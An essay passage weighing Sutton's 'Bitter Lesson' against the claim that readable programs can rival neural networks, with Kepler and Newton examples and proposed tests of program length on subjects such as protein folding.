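In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, concluded from the history of the field that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs once enough computing power was available. Sutton argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the methods that can discover such things. On this view, even a simple learning method has to produce a complex model.

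Sutton's examples are strong evidence about how to build a learner, but weaker evidence about what the finished model must be like, because nobody in those contests was trying to turn a successful network into a readable program. The orbit studies go slightly against him, since Christou and colleagues' networks improved when the researchers built in the simple symmetry that rotating a solar system doesn't change how it moves. Sutton could reply that they used only 100,000 orbits, and that such advantages tend to disappear with enough data and computing power.

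Ruthenis accepts much of the history. In *Research Agenda* he argues that earlier symbolic learning systems failed because searching among symbolic structures is hard. He says that researchers who start with sparse, layered diagrams of concepts and keep changing them to make the search easier soon arrive at something like a neural network.

We can see why from Kepler's third law. Suppose a search knows that T is a power of a but doesn't know which power. If the power can be any number, the search can improve gradually. For Jupiter, a power of 1.4 gives 10.1 years, 1.45 gives 10.9 and 1.5 gives 11.9, so each step brings the answer closer to the true 11.86. The same kind of gradual feedback makes networks easy to train and Simon's safe with clicking dials easy to open. But if the search has to rewrite a program one symbol at a time, most changes break the program or completely change its output,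 and nothing indicates which changes were nearly right.

The best way to get a readable program may be to train an unreadable network and then extract the program from it. This has worked at least once. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of the sun, planets and moons, then used symbolic regression on the trained network to recover Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network and had it treat the force between each pair of bodies as a separate quantity, so they knew where to look for a formula. Ruthenis doesn't yet have a general method for finding where to look in a network.

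### Results that would separate the two views

Most of the evidence so far fits both views. Sutton can point out that the best predictors are unreadable, and Ruthenis can answer that nobody has yet searched properly for readable ones. To test the two views, researchers could take a subject where a neural network predicts well but no theory exists, such as protein folding, and try to turn the network into a readable program. The fair measure is the length of the program plus the length of the corrections its predictions need. If a readable program came close to the network by this measure, Sutton's word "irredeemably" would be wrong for at least one important subject.

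How fast such a program grows as it covers more subjects would be just as informative. If Ruthenis is right, later subjects should reuse concepts from earlier ones, so a readable model of ten subjects should be much shorter than ten separate models. If Sutton is right, each new subject should mostly add its own exceptions, so the length should grow almost in proportion to what the model covers. Researchers could also measure how much more computing sparse networks need than ordinary ones as both get larger. If they still need 100 times as much at the size of today's leading models, readability requires a large but fixed multiple of the computing. If the ratio keeps rising, the readable networks will fall further behind.

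Another useful test would be to give a search raw measurements without indicating which variables matter. The measurements could cover orbits, tides, falling objects and planets that disturb one another, so that only a general law would explain them all. If the search took program length into account and returned Newton's law in readable form, that would be good evidence for the discovery claim, especially if the search later found readable laws for a subject whose laws nobody knew.

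A failure in any of these tests would be harder to interpret than a success. Finding one readable program that predicts proteins well would prove that such a program exists, but a search that finds none may just have been too weak. Sutton's view can therefore gain support only gradually, as better searches keep failing on subjects where the networks succeed.
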